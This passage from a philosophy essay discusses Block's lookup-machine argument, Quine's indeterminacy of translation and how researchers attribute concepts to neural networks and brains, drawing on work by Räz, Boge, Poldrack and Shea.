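6. Therefore the capacity to reply sensibly isn't enough for intelligence, and it matters how a system produces its replies.

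Most of the dispute is about the fifth step. Block supported it with the story of a man who seems to play chess brilliantly against two grandmasters at once, but is only copying each one's moves against the other. In the same way, the wit in the lookup machine's replies belongs to its programmers. Block added that the machine would be just as unintelligent if it had come into existence by accident, with no programmers, because its processing would still be extremely simple.

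Block extended his argument about conversation to behaviour in general. Senses can distinguish only so many different inputs in a given time, so a big enough lookup table could in principle control a robot that acted like a person in every situation. He claimed only that at least one way of producing behaviour isn't intelligent, so his view allows for intelligent Martians whose mental processes are very different from ours. He admitted that he couldn't say much about what the other ways need to count as intelligent.

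The argument also applies to concepts. A sorting robot that has a separate entry for every possible tray, and nothing internal that groups the red pieces, could behave exactly like one that has the concept "red".

### The objection that no one could build it

Block's own figures show how big the machine would have to be. He started from an estimate of 10³⁰ grammatical English sentences of 20 words and supposed that 10¹⁵ of them make sense. With 100 sentences in an hour, there are

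(10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰ = 10¹⁵⁰⁰

conversations, far more than the number of particles in the universe. Block replied that his argument requires only that the machine be logically possible. This reply is right if his opponents are making a claim about what intelligence is. If intelligence just is the capacity to reply sensibly, then nothing could have the capacity without being intelligent, and a single possible exception refutes the claim whether or not anyone could build it.

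The size of the machine matters a great deal, however, if the question is only whether behaviour is good evidence of intelligence. Poldrack (2020), in *The physics of representation*, makes a similar calculation for a greyscale photograph. The photograph has about 1.5 million pixels, each with 256 possible shades, so the number of possible images of that size has about 3.7 million digits. No system could store a response to each one, so an agent that copes with unfamiliar scenes is very unlikely to be a lookup machine.

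Narrow tasks don't offer this protection. Suppose each of the tray's eight slots holds a red cube, a red ball, a blue cube, a blue ball or nothing, and the robot receives the contents as eight code numbers instead of a camera image. There are 5⁸, or 390,625, possible trays, and an ordinary computer could easily store the right moves for all of them. So even if the robot sorted every tray perfectly, that wouldn't show that it groups pieces by colour. To find out, the engineer would have to introduce a new kind of piece or examine the robot's internal workings.

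Dennett commented on an early version of Block's paper in 1978. Block reports that Dennett favoured amending the definition of intelligence to the capacity to respond sensibly by a method that avoids an explosion in the amount of searching required. Block answered that this gives up the original claim, because it sets a condition on internal processing. Block was right, and the amendment brings the two sides much closer together than their slogans suggest. In *True Believers*, Dennett himself argued that complex behaviour severely limits what could be producing it, because a brain of finite size has to represent things compactly.

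Block also objected that the amendment is ambiguous. If a system has to avoid explosive search altogether, humans may not qualify, since our brains may only postpone the explosion long enough. If postponing it is enough, a compact version of the lookup machine might pass a short test. He suggested another counterexample, a computer that imitates someone by calculating the path of every particle in their body, which might need no explosive search. Block thought this computer arguably wouldn't be thinking, but conceded that he had only sketched the argument. Many people will find it less obvious that this computer isn't thinking than that the lookup machine isn't, because the calculation reproduces everything that happens in the person's brain.

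### Quine's rabbit

Even if everyone agreed that an agent has some concept, they would still have to say which one. In his 1960 book *Word and Object*, the philosopher W. V. O. Quine imagined a linguist learning an unknown language with no dictionary or interpreter. A rabbit runs past and a speaker says "Gavagai". The linguist will probably translate this as "rabbit", but the word might instead apply to undetached rabbit parts, or to brief stages in a rabbit's life. Wherever there is a rabbit, there are also rabbit parts and a rabbit stage, so anyone who points at one points at the others.

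The linguist could ask whether this is the same gavagai as the last one. But he would first have to translate the local expression for "the same", and if he translated it as "part of the same animal as", the speaker's answers would fit "rabbit part" just as well. Quine argued that rival translations of the whole language could fit everything its speakers were disposed to say, and that no fact would make one of them correct. This claim is stronger than underdetermination, in which there may be a right answer that the evidence does not identify.

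Experimenters can test whether the sorting robot uses "red" or "cube" by giving it a red ball. They can't do the same for "red piece" and "piece with a red surface still attached to it", because no tray could contain one without the other. The logical problem in animal research falls somewhere between these cases, because experimenters can test a sceptic's list of visible cues once the sceptic stops adding to it.

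### Examples and meanings

Researchers who look for concepts in neural networks usually specify them by examples. Räz (2023) argues in *Methods for identifying emergent concepts in deep neural networks* that this leaves the concepts' meaning open. He distinguishes a concept's extension, the collection of things it applies to, from its meaning, which includes its connections with other concepts (for example, that cats are animals and usually have fur). A set of examples is only part of an extension, and many different meanings can fit the same examples.

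Räz discusses a network trained to classify scenes such as airfields and hangars. Researchers compared the image regions that most strongly activated each unit with regions that a separate program had labelled, and found a unit that seemed to detect aeroplanes. Räz sees two problems. The program has a fixed list of labels, so if the right one isn't on the list, the best match will be wrong. And if people inspect the regions instead, they may see a plane where the network is detecting a shiny tube with horizontal bars.

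Räz calls this a version of Quine's problem, but it is a milder one, because the researchers could show the network a picture of a striped steel pipe, which contains a shiny tube but no plane, and a picture of a plane with matt paint, which isn't shiny. Räz proposes that researchers check whether several methods with different weaknesses find the same concept, and that they build datasets with labels for parts and textures as well as whole objects. He accepts that agreement between methods is never final proof, since it is only as good as the methods.

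Looking inside a system doesn't remove the problem, as a long debate in neuroscience illustrates. Poldrack describes how Kanwisher and colleagues found in 1997 that a region on the underside of the human brain responded more to faces than to other objects, and named it the fusiform face area. Two years later, Gauthier and colleagues reported that it also responded when car experts looked at cars and birdwatchers looked at birds. They proposed that the region handles any objects a person has become expert at telling apart. Almost everyone is an expert on faces, so both descriptions fit the original recordings.

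The researchers had measured the brain directly, but to decide what the activity stood for, they still had to vary what people saw and what those people were expert in. Statistical models can help by estimating how much of the activity each feature explains by itself. But Poldrack points out that the true feature may be one that nobody included in the model.

### More than telling things apart

One way to narrow down which concept an agent uses is to require more than the ability to tell things apart. In 1991 Colin Allen and Marc Hauser argued that an animal can distinguish one kind of thing from another without having a concept of it. For example, ants carry dead nestmates out of the nest, but they do so in response to oleic acid, which forms in decaying bodies. They will also carry out a live ant that has the acid on it. Allen and Hauser proposed that an animal with a concept should be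 able to get information about the same thing from several kinds of perception and use it in several kinds of behaviour.

Boge (2024), in *Functional Concept Proxies and the Actually Smart Hans Problem*, discusses related standards for whether an animal has concepts. The philosopher Elisabeth Camp requires an animal to be able to represent things that aren't in front of it and to recombine its representations, as a dog might if it treated another dog sometimes as a hunting partner and sometimes as a threat. Newen and Bartels based their standard on the parrot Alex, who could answer questions about whether two objects, even unfamiliar ones, had the same colour or shape. They proposed that an animal has a concept of one colour only if it also has concepts of a contrasting colour and of at least two properties of another type, such as two shapes, that can combine with the colours.

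A robot that uses colour only to choose a bin would fail these tests. Whether it lacks the concept "red" is largely a question about words. Everyone can agree that it would put a red cone in bin A and couldn't report that two cones match. The choice of word matters only because it affects what people expect the robot to do. Someone who hears that the robot "has the concept red" may assume that it could find a matching pair, so it is safer to list what the robot can do.

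### Features that people have no word for

Boge applies similar standards to neural networks and concludes that they have "functional concept proxies". A proxy is something in a system that plays the same causal role as a concept in one set of tasks but not in some other task. He cites work by Bau and colleagues on a network that generates pictures. When they switched off units associated with trees, trees disappeared from the pictures, so those units played the causal role of a concept. But the network also had units that put greyish-violet smudges in its pictures of bedrooms. Boge argues that someone with a concept of beds wouldn't connect them with smudges, and that the network had probably learned only which pixels go together.

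The smudges are weak evidence for this, because a network could have one group of units that represents beds well and another that malfunctions. The researchers improved the pictures by switching off the faulty units. Better evidence would come from tasks in which the bed units themselves had to do something new. Boge also wrote about networks from before 2024, and expected the case for attributing real concepts to get stronger as systems learned from several kinds of input.

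Boge's more important point is that networks may track features for which people have no concept. Clever Hans, a horse in early 20th-century Germany, seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to subtle cues from people. Boge describes the opposite case, which he calls the "Actually Smart Hans Problem", where a network succeeds because it has found a feature that holds across new cases but that researchers can't recognise.

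One way to look for such features comes from particle physics. Chang and colleagues trained a network to identify simulated collisions that produced a hypothetical particle. They did not give it the particle's mass, which physicists calculate from other measurements. They then reweighted the data so that the mass no longer distinguished these collisions from the rest. In one version of the simulation, the network then did no better than guessing, so it had been relying on information about mass. In another version, it still did somewhat better than guessing until the team also removed a variable related to the angles at which particles scattered.

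The same method could reveal a feature with no name. If a network still beat chance after physicists had removed every variable they could think of, it would have to be using something else, even if they couldn't say what. So there can be a fact about which feature a network uses when nobody has a word for it, but the right answer may not be on anyone's list of candidates.

Sometimes there are too many words instead. Boge describes a network called SciNet, which learned to predict the motion of a pendulum. Of three units in its narrowest layer, one tracked the damping constant and another the spring constant, each divided by the mass, while the third was barely active. But the spring constant *k* divided by the mass *m* is also the square of the pendulum's natural frequency ω₀:

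k/m = ω₀²

A physicist could give the unit either label. Both labels would lead to the same predictions about the unit and the pendulum, so no experiment could support one over the other.

### Which disagreements make a difference?

For an investigator's purposes, a dispute is verbal if both sides would expect the same results from every experiment. The choices between SciNet's two labels and between "red piece" and "piece with a red surface still attached to it" are verbal. The dispute over the fusiform face area is not verbal, because the two sides expect different responses from a person who takes up birdwatching.

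The lookup machine is harder to classify. If Dennett, Shea and Block all had its complete program and knew every reply it would ever give, they would make the same predictions but could still disagree about whether it was intelligent. Block denied that this would be a dispute about a word. He compared "intelligence" to the name of a natural kind, such as "gold". Fool's gold can pass all the everyday tests for gold without being gold. The comparison is reasonable if the systems we call intelligent share a single underlying kind of processing, but Block himself doubted that they do, which makes it less helpful.

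Realism and instrumentalism lead to different expectations about agents whose behaviour is incoherent. An instrumentalist attributes goals on the basis of patterns in behaviour, so the behaviour must be somewhat coherent before there are any goals to attribute. Shea points out that realists don't need this requirement. An agent could represent two goals internally but have no stable way of weighing them, and so undo with one action what it had achieved with another. He expects this danger to grow as agents become more sophisticated, and argues that engineers will have to use design or training to keep an agent's goals consistent.

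The robot described earlier sorts half the time by colour and half by shape. Someone who thinks there is no fact about which concept it uses has little reason to look further. A realist might suspect that the network encodes both, and that small fluctuations determine which one controls the arm on each trial. If so, suppressing the information about either one should make the robot sort purely by the other. Dennett could accept the outcome whether or not this prediction held, since he regarded the brain's internal organisation as a separate empirical question, but his account of belief gives no reason to make the prediction.
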